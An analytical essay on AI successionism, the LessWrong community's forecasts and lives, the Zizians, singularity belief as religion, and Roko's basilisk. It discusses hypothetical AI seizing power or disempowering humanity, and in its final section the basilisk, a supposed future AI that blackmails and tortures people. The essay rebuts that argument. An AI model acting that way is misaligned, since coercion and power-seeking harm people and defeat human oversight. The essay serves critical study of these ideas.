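Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suspects that successionism spreads partly because it is comforting. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that watching AI advance while knowing the risks is painful, and that believing replacement is heroic or inevitable takes the pain away. That may well explain why someone building AI would find the view attractive, but comforting beliefs are sometimes true, so the arguments for successionism still need answers.

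Some believers argue from evolution that humans are only one more stage. Nearly all the species that ever lived are extinct, and they think something more adaptable will replace us as we replaced the Neanderthals. Shapiro uses a scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark to explain why machines might be more adaptable. An insect's genes largely fix its body and behaviour. People can learn new behaviour but can't change their bodies much. A machine could redesign both its software and its hardware.

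In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), a defender of transhumanism, replies that new forms of life usually don't wipe out the old ones. He points out that bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved, and that birds and lizards diversified alongside mammals. But these examples favour his case. Bacteria survive among us because they live in ways we don't, whereas Neanderthals, who lived much as our ancestors did, are extinct, as is every other human species but ours. The history of life therefore doesn't allow a confident prediction of either extinction or coexistence. Much would depend on whether AI competed with people for land and energy.

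Even if replacement were certain, that wouldn't make it good. Everyone alive today will die, but it is still wrong to kill them. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Ćirković quotes, tries to give a reason to welcome replacement. He argues that AIs are "literally our descendants" and that natural selection favours instincts to help one's descendants, however strange they are. Biological descendants inherit genes and AIs don't, but the comparison has some basis because an AI inherits a great deal of human language and thought from its training data. Still, people ignore what natural selection favours whenever they use contraception, and few of them think this is wrong.

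### Is it a prejudice to favour humans?

Another argument is that loyalty to humanity is like racism. Skin colour doesn't make a person's suffering matter less, and it is hard to see why being made of silicon would. On this view, if an AI could feel and think as we do, its interests would count as much as ours, so preferring a human future to an equally happy AI future would be prejudice.

The argument supports equal concern for AIs, but equal concern doesn't make anyone replaceable. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. He would have a strong case if the AIs were conscious. But someone who thinks all nations matter equally can still object to one nation displacing another, and would normally cite that equality as the reason. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça,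 2024) holds that humanity has absolute intrinsic value because humans are sentient, conscious and rational. An AI might share those qualities without reducing the value of humans. Lavazza and Vilaça think a successor would be worth considering if something else, such as an incurable virus, were about to end humanity anyway.

*Why I am not a successionist*, a post on LessWrong, concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans. But its author prefers humans, as people prefer their own families to strangers with similar traits. A successionist can answer that racists also say they prefer their own kind, which is a fair warning about how far such a preference can go. A mother may feed her own child first, but she may not take food from someone else's. If conscious AIs already existed, a preference for humans would be a poor excuse for mistreating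 them. It is a much better reason for not building a successor, because declining to create someone doesn't take anything from anyone.

### Could a larger mind matter more?

The most ambitious argument is about total value. If joy, understanding and love are good, then a mind that could have vastly more of them would be worth more than a human mind, and a galaxy full of such minds would be worth more than the Earth. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximize well-being, might risk human extinction to create a universe of blissful AIs.

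The case for welcoming replacement depends on the successors being conscious. If they aren't, the universe would contain brilliant machines and nobody to enjoy anything. Nobody has a test for AI consciousness that most researchers accept, and asking the AIs wouldn't help much, because one that learned from human writing could describe joy convincingly whether or not it felt any.

A successionist might answer that the gamble is worth taking. Suppose an AI future would be a million times as valuable as a human one if the AIs were conscious, and worthless if they weren't. Even a 1% chance of consciousness would then make it worth 10,000 times as much on average. But the same reasoning can favour waiting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the successors would feel nothing, and that a century of research would halve it. If their civilisation could last a billion years, waiting a century would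 lose a ten-millionth of its value and save an expected 5%. Hurrying makes sense only if waiting is dangerous. If humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying itself some other way, the risk over a century is about 9.5%, which outweighs the 5% gain from waiting. At 0.01% a year, the risk is only about 1%, so it would be better to wait.

The argument also doesn't require anyone to remove humans. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that used the rest could leave people their planet while giving up almost no energy. And many people reject the idea of judging outcomes by adding up happiness. They think it would be wrong to kill one person to make room for two happier ones, even though total happiness would rise.

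### Consent

Most people have not agreed to be replaced, and it is hard to see how they could. A patient can consent to brain surgery only for themselves. Torres writes that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligence or digital posthumans to take over. This is an assertion, not a poll result, though Williams also reports that handing control to AI is extremely unpopular with the public.

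Sutton comes closest to answering the objection about consent when he says that most people have little influence over big decisions anyway, such as who controls nuclear weapons. That is true, but people who have no say over nuclear weapons are still entitled to object if someone uses them. Torres quotes Altman as saying that if he weren't involved in building AI, he would want to know why the people building it "get to decide what happens to me". Successionists don't have a good reply. Faggella could say that a worthy successor would be important enough to make consent irrelevant, but people could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any atrocity.

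### Is merging a kind of extinction?

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) thinks the word "successionism" is too lenient on most of the movement. Torres separates people who want independent AIs to displace humans from people who want to become the successors themselves, by merging with AI or uploading their minds, but calls both groups pro-extinctionists because posthumans replace our species in both futures. The examples include Altman, for his plan to merge, and Amodei, who has written that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations".

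Torres distinguishes the "coexistence view", in which ordinary humans live on beside posthumans, from the "replacement view", in which humans disappear. But Torres thinks coexistence would fail, because unaltered humans would contribute nothing that posthumans needed while using land and energy that posthumans could put to other purposes.

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) compares believers who welcome humanity's replacement with twentieth-century eugenicists, who had ambitions for certain groups within the human species. The essay begins with an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated for some time before saying "Yes". He then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

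Transhumanists reply that voluntary change isn't killing. They argue that someone who replaces a failing heart is still alive, and that the same is true of someone who replaces much more. This assumes the person survives the procedure, which is doubtful for uploading. Transhumanists also generally want individuals to decide for themselves, unlike the eugenicists, who forced sterilisation on people. Ćirković writes that most transhumanists don't see the extinction of ordinary humanity as necessary, unavoidable or desirable, and that even a world without human bodies could keep human values.

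Part of this dispute is about what "humanity" means. Suppose that over three centuries everyone freely chooses to become software, and everyone survives the change. Torres and a transhumanist could agree on all of these facts, yet Torres would say that humanity had gone extinct, meaning the species *Homo sapiens*, while the transhumanist would say that humanity was flourishing, meaning the people and their descendants. The same ambiguity affects the philosopher Toby Ord's promise that "trillions of years lie ahead of us". The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* points out that the problem is the word "us", since human bodies could never reach most of that future.

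Agreeing on a definition of "extinction" wouldn't end the argument, because people also disagree about what is worth keeping. When the last speakers of a language raise their children in another one, nobody dies, but many people still think something valuable has been lost. Someone could feel the same about the disappearance of human bodies. But "extinction" usually suggests mass death, so using it for a voluntary change makes the change sound like a crime before anyone has shown that it harms a person.

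Torres's factual claims are stronger. One is that posthumans would not tolerate humans for long. The calculations about sunlight show that posthumans would easily have enough resources to do so, but whether they would want to depends on their values, which nobody can know yet. Another is that the change would not stay voluntary. Altman himself argues for merging on the grounds that humans who don't merge will come into conflict with AI. If he is right, people will merge out of fear, but the transhumanist defence depends on their being free to refuse.

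## Who are the believers, and how does the belief shape their lives?

Nobody has counted the people who expect a singularity, or how many of them hope to merge with AI, how many fear it and how many would gladly make way for it. The longest record of what any part of the community thinks is the LessWrong census, a questionnaire that volunteers have run in most years since 2009. Respondents answer questions about their work, religion and relationships, when they expect the singularity, and humanity's chance of surviving the century.

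### How the census works

The organiser posts a link to the survey on LessWrong and usually leaves it open for about a month. Anyone can answer, and those who do often say so in the comments, where other readers upvote them. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) also invited answers from people who see themselves as merely "rationalist adjacent". The keenest readers answer first, and 172 of the 186 people in the *2022 Survey Results* responded in the first week.

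The LessWrong census respondents are volunteers from one website, so they can't represent all believers. The census misses nearly all of the millions who subscribe to r/singularity. It also includes people who came to LessWrong for essays about reasoning and have little interest in AI. In 2023, "AI content" was a common answer to both what was best and what was worst about the site.

Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, reaches more people than the LessWrong census by emailing its own survey to every subscriber. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents, about twenty times as many as took the LessWrong census in 2024. The LessWrong respondents change from year to year. Only 31% of those in 2023 said they had taken an earlier census, so a change in the average answer doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

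### When do they expect the singularity?

The table gives the median answers. The fourth column shows the range that contains the middle half of the dates, and the last column gives the chance that humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people.

| Census | Respondents | Median year of the singularity | Middle half of answers | Median chance of avoiding catastrophe |
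|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 | – | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 2050–2150 | 80% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 2089 | 2060–2150 | 80% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 2090 | 2060–2150 | 80% |
| 2022 | 186 | 2043 | 2035–2060 | 70% |
| 2023 | 558 | 2040 | 2033–2060 | 65% |
| 2024 | 279 | 2040 | 2032–2060 | 70% |

The last figure for 2024 was converted from the median answer of 30% to that year's question, which seems to have asked for the chance of a catastrophe.

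The typical respondent to the LessWrong census expected to wait 58 years for the singularity in 2009, 76 years in 2014 and 21 years in 2022. Better AI is the obvious explanation for the recent drop, but the respondents had changed too. The share who worked in AI or studied it rose from 2.8% in 2014 to 18% in 2022. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to work on it, and more reason to stay on a website that increasingly discusses it. The census can't separate these effects. But AI researchers also brought their forecasts forward sharply between 2022 and 2023, so the change in respondents probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

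The medians also leave out people who gave no date. A reader commenting on the draft questions in the *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024) pointed out that a blank answer could come from someone who thinks a singularity very unlikely or from someone who was bored. In 2022, 132 of the 186 respondents gave a usable date, and three-quarters of those dates were no later than 2060. Even if the other 54 respondents all thought the singularity would never come, the median for the whole group would be the 93rd-earliest date, which is still no later than 2060.

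The question doesn't specify which meaning of "singularity" applies, but answers to another question hint at what respondents had in mind. In 2023 the median respondent expected AI to be able to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2030, ten years before the median date for the singularity. The gap between two medians isn't quite the same as the gap a typical respondent expects, but it suggests that many expect a slow takeoff.

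The chance of catastrophe is also not a P(doom), because it covers every cause, not just AI. In 2014, the census asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity. An engineered pandemic was chosen by 21% of respondents, and AI and nuclear war by about 16% each. Yudkowsky had founded the community partly to get people thinking about AI, but most members thought another disaster was more likely.

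Hope has grown along with fear. The median estimate of the chance that someone alive today will live to be 1,000 was 10% in 2011, 20% in 2023 and 25% in 2024. Some people hold both expectations. In 2014, respondents who thought such long lives more likely tended to give humanity a slightly worse chance of reaching 2100, though the correlation was weak (−0.13). The commentary on those results apparently gets the direction of the correlation wrong, because the question was labelled "global catastrophic risk" but the answers were chances of avoiding a catastrophe.

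### Who takes the census?

The median age of survey respondents rose from 25 in 2011 to 29 in 2023 and 31 in 2024. In 2023, about 89% were male at birth, 79% were white and not Hispanic, and half lived in the United States. More than half worked with computers or studied them, including the 16% in AI.

Two-thirds of respondents in 2023 were atheists who didn't consider themselves spiritual. Another 10% were spiritual atheists, 14% were agnostic, and about 6% believed in God in a conventional sense, though 60% had grown up in families that did. Politically, 32% called themselves liberals, 25% libertarians, 22% social democrats and 2% conservatives. Libertarians are still common, but the community no longer has the politics of the Extropians.

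Most respondents read the LessWrong website for about ten minutes a day. In 2023, 60% had never been to a meetup, but about 12% said they met other members in person "all the time", and 16% had been in a relationship with someone from the community, including partners who joined later. In 2024, 13% had found a job or an employee through the community. In the 2023 census, 40 people named their family as the most important community in their lives, 33 wrote something like "rationality", and five named a church.

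In 2012, one survey respondent described LessWrong as a "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter". The 2022 census asked, "Answer honestly: In your own view, is LessWrong a cult?" Of the 169 people who answered, 10% said yes, 27% maybe and 63% no. Some were surely joking, since the questions just before it asked whether a stranger in a hooded robe had ever offered them the secrets of the universe and, if not, whether they were disappointed.

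Members aren't the best judges of whether their group is a cult, and people who left in disgust are unlikely to have taken the census. But a group that punished doubt probably wouldn't ask members about it, or publish the result when more than a third of them didn't answer no. The result fits a community that likes to criticise itself. It is weak evidence about the community's smaller circles, where people may live and work together and depend on one another for money.

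### How worried are they, compared with other people?

In February 2026, leaders of organisations and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting about threats to humanity's survival. Two and a half years earlier, AI Impacts had surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The table compares both surveys with the LessWrong census.

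| Who answered | What they were estimating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong users, 2023 (493 answers) | A catastrophe from any cause that kills over 90% of people by 2100 | 35% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 (59 answers) | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome from advanced AI | about 5% |

LessWrong users look more pessimistic than people who work on the problem full time, but the two groups were asked different questions. A plague that killed 95% of humanity would count in the first row, but not in the second if the survivors recovered.

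The safety leaders disagreed widely. Their estimates of the risk ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Only nine of the 59 gave 70% or more, so MIRI's figure of over 90% is extreme even among people who have made AI risk their career. Their median date for AGI was 2033, and those who expected it sooner tended to be more worried, though the correlation between date and risk was weak (−0.25).

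They also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought it quite likely that humans would permanently lose control, and added that such a future might still be good. Another didn't count AIs running the world as disempowerment if they ran it in line with what people would want on reflection. Someone who welcomed a handover to benevolent AI could therefore give a low estimate while expecting much the same future as someone who gave a high one.

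When asked where the field should put more effort, 73% of respondents chose the danger that people will use AI to seize power, for example to build a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to the danger that AI will seize power for itself, the scenario that made the community famous. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards devoting more.

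The guest list shaped these results. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they already shared a set of views, and had sent them essays beforehand arguing for some of the survey's main conclusions. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. An organiser replied that many guests had formed their opinions long before, and had probably answered before reading much. Even if that is right, people who think AI is harmless don't usually become leaders in AI safety, so few of them were probably invited.

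The survey of AI researchers has less of this problem, since publishing a paper on machine learning doesn't require any view about extinction. But only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Their forecasts also depended heavily on wording. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every *occupation*, they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the second milestone can hardly come 69 years after the first. The researchers know how today's systems work, but they don't seem to have settled views about the future, and that presumably applies to their 5% estimate too.

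In an April 2023 YouGov poll of more than 20,000 American adults, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. But few think of it unprompted, since only 0.6% of Americans called technology the country's top problem at the end of 2025. Many people share the community's fear in a mild form, but believers think about it more often and sometimes act on it.

### Preparing to be frozen

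Cryonics is a useful test of whether people act on these beliefs, because signing up takes money and paperwork. Members usually use life insurance to pay Alcor or a similar organisation to freeze their body or head after death. The share of respondents who had signed up or were finishing the paperwork was 4.3% in both 2011 and 2014, 2.9% in 2022, 4.6% in 2023 and 5.0% in 2024.

That rate is very high by ordinary standards. The main American providers together have a few thousand living members, or roughly one for every 100,000 Americans. But it is low for a community whose median member gives a frozen person a 10% chance of revival, since someone who wants to live for centuries might think that chance worth an insurance premium. Another 21.5% of respondents in 2023 said they would like to sign up but hadn't got around to it.

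Scott Alexander compared newcomers with long-standing, active members in the 2013 census. On average, the newcomers gave cryonics a 21% chance of working and the experienced members gave it 15%. Yet 13% of the experienced members had signed up for it, and none of the newcomers had. He concluded that the community makes people more willing to act on an idea that is probably false but would matter a great deal if true, without making them more credulous.

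That reading is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The people who stayed for years may have been unusual from the start, and some had probably signed up before they saw LessWrong. They also had more time to do the paperwork. The difference between 21% and 15% was only marginally significant, so it could be chance, but the difference in sign-ups is less likely to be chance.

Donations also come from a committed minority. In 2014 respondents gave an average of $512 a year to MIRI and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, but at least three-quarters of those who answered gave nothing. In the 2013 census, self-described effective altruists gave the two organisations an average of about $800, and everyone else gave an average of $53.

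### Careers, savings and children

The belief has probably affected believers' careers more than any other part of their lives. The share of LessWrong census respondents working in AI rose more than fivefold between 2014 and 2023. Some of them would have gone into AI anyway because the industry was booming, and others joined LessWrong because they already worked in AI. But in 2024, 24% of respondents considered themselves part of the AI alignment community, and another 29% said they "sorta" did. The 2024 census also asked respondents to name the most important problem in their field and explain why they weren't working on it, and about 45% replied that they were.

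People who choose such a career, unlike those in most professions, have to consider whether their job makes the catastrophe more likely. A safety researcher at an AI company may make its models less dangerous, but may also help the company build stronger ones sooner. In an informal poll of effective altruists, the typical respondent thought it acceptable to do safety work at the leading companies. One guest at the 2026 summit complained that most training fellowships in AI safety had become internship programmes for those companies. When the guests chose up to three areas that most needed more money and people, advocacy and government policy came out on top, and only 15% picked technical safety research. A young believer who has spent years studying machine learning may now hear that the field has more need of people in advocacy and policy.

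Some believers have also stopped planning for old age. Nate Soares of MIRI told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he didn't put money into a retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. That is reasonable for someone who puts the chance of extinction above 90%, but less so for someone who puts it at 25%, the safety leaders' median, and so by their own estimate still has a 75% chance of needing retirement savings.

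Optimists have their own argument against saving, since a superintelligence might make everyone so rich that a pension would be pointless. Neither this argument nor the pessimists' covers the possibility that AI takes a person's job without killing them or making them rich. That person would need savings even more, so anyone who gives this outcome a substantial chance should arguably save more than other people do.

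Deciding whether to have children is harder, because a parent who expects a catastrophe must consider what the child would go through. Julia Wise, a well-known effective altruist and a mother, wrote in 2024 that she couldn't tell whether the future was about to get much darker or brighter, and wondered whether she should raise her children differently. Parents have always prepared children for a world they couldn't foresee, but they could usually assume it would need skilled adults.

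The census shows little sign that short timelines put people off having children. In six censuses between 2012 and 2024, the share of respondents who wanted children, or more children, stayed between 30% and 36%. Over roughly the same period, the median predicted date for the singularity moved from about 2090 to 2040, well within the lifetime of a child born today. The averages could hide opposite effects if fear makes some people decide against a family while hope makes others want one, but a large effect in one direction should have shown up by now.

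### Hope and despair

Surveys reach hundreds of people but can't show what it is like to live with the belief, so anthropologists have tried to find out by spending time with believers. Beth Singler did fieldwork among transhumanists and groups interested in superintelligence, in person and by following their discussions online. In a 2019 article, she called the result an anthropology of anxiety. She described both "existential hope" and "existential despair" as responses to the same predicted future. She takes seriously feelings that believers themselves might dismiss as irrational. Her fieldwork can't show how common those feelings are, because people who are calmly getting on with their lives have little reason to post about it.

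For his book *On Not Dying* (2020), Abou Farman did fieldwork among people he calls immortalists, who hope to extend their lives indefinitely through technology, and researched other institutions that deal with the end of life. He argues that immortalists face a difficulty shared by anyone without religious belief. Medicine treats each death as something to prevent, yet secular culture expects people to accept death in general, which immortalists refuse to do. On this account, cryonics is less eccentric than it looks because it takes an ordinary medical attitude further than doctors do. The comparison explains the wish for cryonics well, but doctors have evidence that their treatments work, and nobody has revived a person preserved by cryonics.

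On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky made the community's best-known statement of despair, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". The date let readers treat it as a joke, but he plainly meant much of it. He thought humanity was very unlikely to survive, and suggested that people measure their work by how much it improved the odds. This gave readers a reason to keep working even if they didn't expect to succeed. He also warned them not to abandon ordinary ethics out of desperation. Some were still frightened to hear this from the person who had taught them how to think about the problem.

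In 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an account of a psychotic episode she had in 2017. She linked it partly to the secrecy and pressure of a workplace where people believed the fate of the world might depend on them. Other members of the community disputed this, and some thought a particular social circle around MIRI had done more harm than MIRI itself. Her account can't establish what caused her illness, but it shows how heavily the belief can weigh on someone whose job, friends and hopes for the world all belong to the same small group, and who can't step away as easily as a casual reader of LessWrong.

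### The Zizians

The extreme case is a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, after the blogger Ziz LaSota, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe. LaSota's writings combined fear of AI with strict veganism, an unusual theory about the two halves of the brain, and the idea that people should never give in to threats, whatever the consequences. LaSota came to see MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality as corrupt. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a retreat for the centre's alumni.

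By 2025 the authorities had linked six deaths to people around the group. In November 2022 a landlord in Vallejo, California, shot and killed one of the group's associates during a fight in which the landlord was badly wounded. Prosecutors said his tenants had attacked him, and charged two survivors with attempted murder and with murder over their companion's death. At the end of that year someone shot and killed another associate's parents in Pennsylvania.

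In January 2025 an attacker stabbed the Vallejo landlord to death before he could testify, and prosecutors charged a man with ties to the group. Three days later a US Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont. A grand jury indicted the member's companion for murder that August. Police had arrested LaSota in Maryland in February, on charges that included trespassing and gun offences but not homicide. At the end of August 2025 nobody faced charges over the deaths in Pennsylvania, and no court had convicted anyone of any of the killings, so much of this account rests on allegations by police and prosecutors.

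Rationalists had been warning one another about the Zizians for years, and one had put up a website describing the group as dangerous. They point out that the Zizians had broken with the community and regarded its institutions as enemies, and that thousands of people hold the same beliefs about AI and have never hurt anyone. Critics reply that the community had taught its members to follow an argument to its conclusion, however strange, and had told them that everything was at stake.

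The critics are right that this belief can be dangerous. If someone truly believes that the future of all life depends on what they do, almost any act can seem justified, and a clever person can find an argument for it. But the belief alone can't explain the violence, or violence would be far more common. The Zizians had also cut themselves off from friends who might have told them they were wrong, and some were living in vehicles on the land of a man who wanted to evict them. Isolation and disputes over rent have also led to violence among people with no opinion about AI.

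## Is belief in the singularity a religion?

People have compared this belief to religion since the community was young. In a 1998 novel, the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", and critics now usually say "the rapture of the nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture, Jesus will lift the faithful bodily into heaven. The science journalist John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, uses the harsher word "cult". In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) writes that Singularitarians are "too smart to worship God, so they worship tech".

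Whether the critics are right depends largely on what they mean by a religion.

### Two definitions

In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as "the belief in Spiritual Beings". Under content-based definitions like this, a religion has to involve gods, spirits or something else beyond nature. By that test, belief in the singularity is not a religion, because a superintelligence, however powerful, would be a machine that runs on electricity and obeys the laws of physics. In the documentary *Transcendent Man*, Kurzweil considers whether God exists and answers, half joking, "Not yet". The god he has in mind would be a product of engineering.

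Other scholars define religion by what it does for people. The historian David Chidester describes it as a way of working out "what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci applies this definition to transhumanist groups. He concludes that they qualify because they give members a purpose, a community and a sense of transcendence, even though they call themselves philosophical or scientific. He borrows Chidester's term "authentic fake" for a practice that isn't a genuine religion but functions as one.

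Tylor's definition fits poorly with forms of Buddhism in which gods hardly matter, while Chidester's is so broad that he has applied the same approach to baseball, Coca-Cola and rock and roll. If belief in the singularity is a religion only in the sense that baseball is one, calling it a religion reveals little about whether its predictions are true. Geraci's main argument is more specific because it concerns what believers predict.

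### Apocalyptic AI

Geraci argues that Moravec and Kurzweil tell the same story as ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. These include the Book of Revelation, as well as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, which Jewish authors wrote after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 AD. In these texts, good people suffer in a world ruled by evil, but God will soon defeat that evil and establish a new kingdom where the righteous will live forever in glorified bodies.

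Geraci compared belief in the singularity to apocalyptic religion in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), and used the title as his name for the modern version. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists its four features. The table shows whether each feature fits each camp.

| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Believers who hope to merge | Believers who expect extinction |
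|---|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology | Human values against an AI that doesn't share them |
| Alienation from it | The righteous suffer | Brains learn slowly, forget and die | Weak, since they mainly want to save the present world |
| An expected new world | God's kingdom | Intelligence spreads through the universe | None, unless people solve alignment |
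| Purified bodies | Angelic bodies for the righteous | Uploaded minds in robotic or virtual bodies | None, unless people solve alignment |

Some of Moravec's and Kurzweil's ideas closely resemble Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Moravec wrote that the worst thing about death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". He expected a "Mind Fire" of machine intelligence to sweep across the universe, and Kurzweil describes the universe "waking up". Both think that future computers could resurrect the dead by simulating them accurately enough, and Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's papers in the hope of resurrecting him this way. Moravec's timetable is also similar to that of Revelation, in which Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem appears. Moravec expected robots to give people a long, comfortable retirement before biological life gave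 way to machines.

The first feature fits less well. The ancient division is moral, and God judges people by which side they are on. Kurzweil thinks the body is outdated but not wicked, and in his future nobody is damned. He also isn't a dualist in the philosophical sense, since he thinks a mind is a pattern that always needs something physical to run on. Geraci acknowledges some exceptions among the authors, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who wants to add computers to human brains while keeping the bodies.

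The four features are also broad enough to describe ordinary medicine. Doctors separate the healthy from the sick, hate what disease does to people, hope for a world without it and alter their patients' bodies. Yet few people would call the eradication of smallpox a religious event. Moravec and Kurzweil differ from doctors mostly in expecting the resurrection of the dead and the awakening of the universe, and recent progress in AI does little to support either idea.

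Geraci thinks the resemblance is inherited. He contrasts the West with Japan, whose Buddhist and Shinto traditions don't separate spirit from matter so sharply. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. The dream of leaving the body for a machine spread mainly in the West. That suggests the dream doesn't come from computer science alone, though Japan and America differ in many other ways. Interest in the idea also varied among Western engineers. In Geraci's survey, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books he calls Apocalyptic AI. But when he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed such claims.

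Believers who expect extinction fit the pattern much less well. In an extract that ThePrint published from a later book, Geraci points out that a religious apocalypse is the beginning of a better world. He calls Hollywood films that show only the end "eschatological", meaning about last things. By that standard, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is not apocalyptic either.

Religion News Service finds another similarity, which is that religious and AI prophets both say some people will be spared on a condition, either that they are faithful or that they align AI with human values. But a Christian can be saved by their own faith, whereas in Yudkowsky's account even those who believe him will die with everyone else unless the AI companies stop. A closer biblical parallel is Jonah, who announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days. Its people changed their ways and the city survived, which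 is the outcome a prophet who gives that kind of warning should hope for.

The two camps still have much in common. Many people who fear extinction also hope that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing and end poverty. *Technological Singularity* (Mareš, 2026) describes paradise and extinction as two halves of one myth, each making the other more believable. This fits Yudkowsky's history quite well. At seventeen he wanted everyone to hurry towards the singularity because it would change everything, and he now wants everyone to stop for the same reason.

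### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko came up with a kind of hell, a feature missing from Geraci's list. He used timeless decision theory, a method Yudkowsky had invented for making choices.

The easiest way to understand the method is through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version on the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* page, they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing), so defecting is the right choice under the standard theory.

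If the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice. You will then either both get $10 or both get $1, so you should cooperate. The two choices are linked because the same reasoning produces both, even though yours doesn't cause your copy's. Yudkowsky's theory takes account of such links, even between players who live at different times.

Roko's argument went roughly like this:

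1. People may one day build a superintelligence that wants the best for humanity. The earlier it exists, the more good it can do, so it would want people in its past to have done more to bring it about.
2. It can't send them a message. But if they understood its reasoning well enough, they could predict that it would punish anyone who knew about the dangers facing humanity and didn't give all their spare income to reducing them.
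3. That prediction would work as a threat before the AI existed. The AI would therefore have a reason to be the kind that carries the threat out.
4. The threat can only influence people who have thought of it, so they are the ones the AI would punish. Anyone who reads the argument is now in danger.

The last step gave the idea its name, after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills people who see it. The anthropologist Beth Singler explains in *Don't read this post* (2016) that death would be no escape, because the AI could torture a perfect simulation of the person.

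Roko concluded from the basilisk that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had proposed, though people often describe the basilisk as a trick to get donations for Yudkowsky's institute. When another user remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

Within hours Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, told him in capital letters not to think in such detail about blackmail by superintelligences, deleted the post and banned the subject. Roko had mentioned that one person at the institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". The ban lasted more than five years and made the basilisk famous. In 2014 Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and Elon Musk and the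 musician Grimes reportedly got together over a shared pun on its name.

Most of the LessWrong users who commented had rejected the argument, but the ban stopped them from explaining why, and many outsiders took it as proof that the community believed the argument. Yudkowsky, the site's founder, later said that he had been foolish to shout and that Roko's version was obviously wrong, but that he had worried about other versions someone might invent. His comments from 2010 partly support this account, but they also show that he took some form of the danger seriously, because one reason he gave for deleting the post was that it might give "distant superintelligences a motive" to carry out blackmail.

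The argument fails for several reasons. Once the AI exists, the past is fixed, and torturing people would use resources without making the AI exist any sooner. A defender could answer that the same reasoning would lead you to defect against your own copy. But cooperating with a copy makes sense because you know exactly how it thinks, and nobody knows that about a future superintelligence. An AI that benefited from the threat would do best if people believed it and the AI then didn't carry it out. Threatening someone who never gives in to blackmail is also pointless. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI that tortured people for failing to donate would not be acting on human values.

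Singler compares the basilisk with the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that believing in God is the best bet, because a believer gives up little and may gain eternal happiness, while an unbeliever risks losing it. Both arguments multiply a small probability by an enormous stake, and both are flawed because they leave out other possible gods. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance of an AI that tortures everyone who didn't help to create it, and an equal chance of an AI that tortures everyone who did. Helping then doesn't change your risk. The basilisk argument has a further weakness, because this AI will exist only if people build it, whereas God's existence doesn't depend on what people do. If everyone ignored the threat, there would be nothing to fear.

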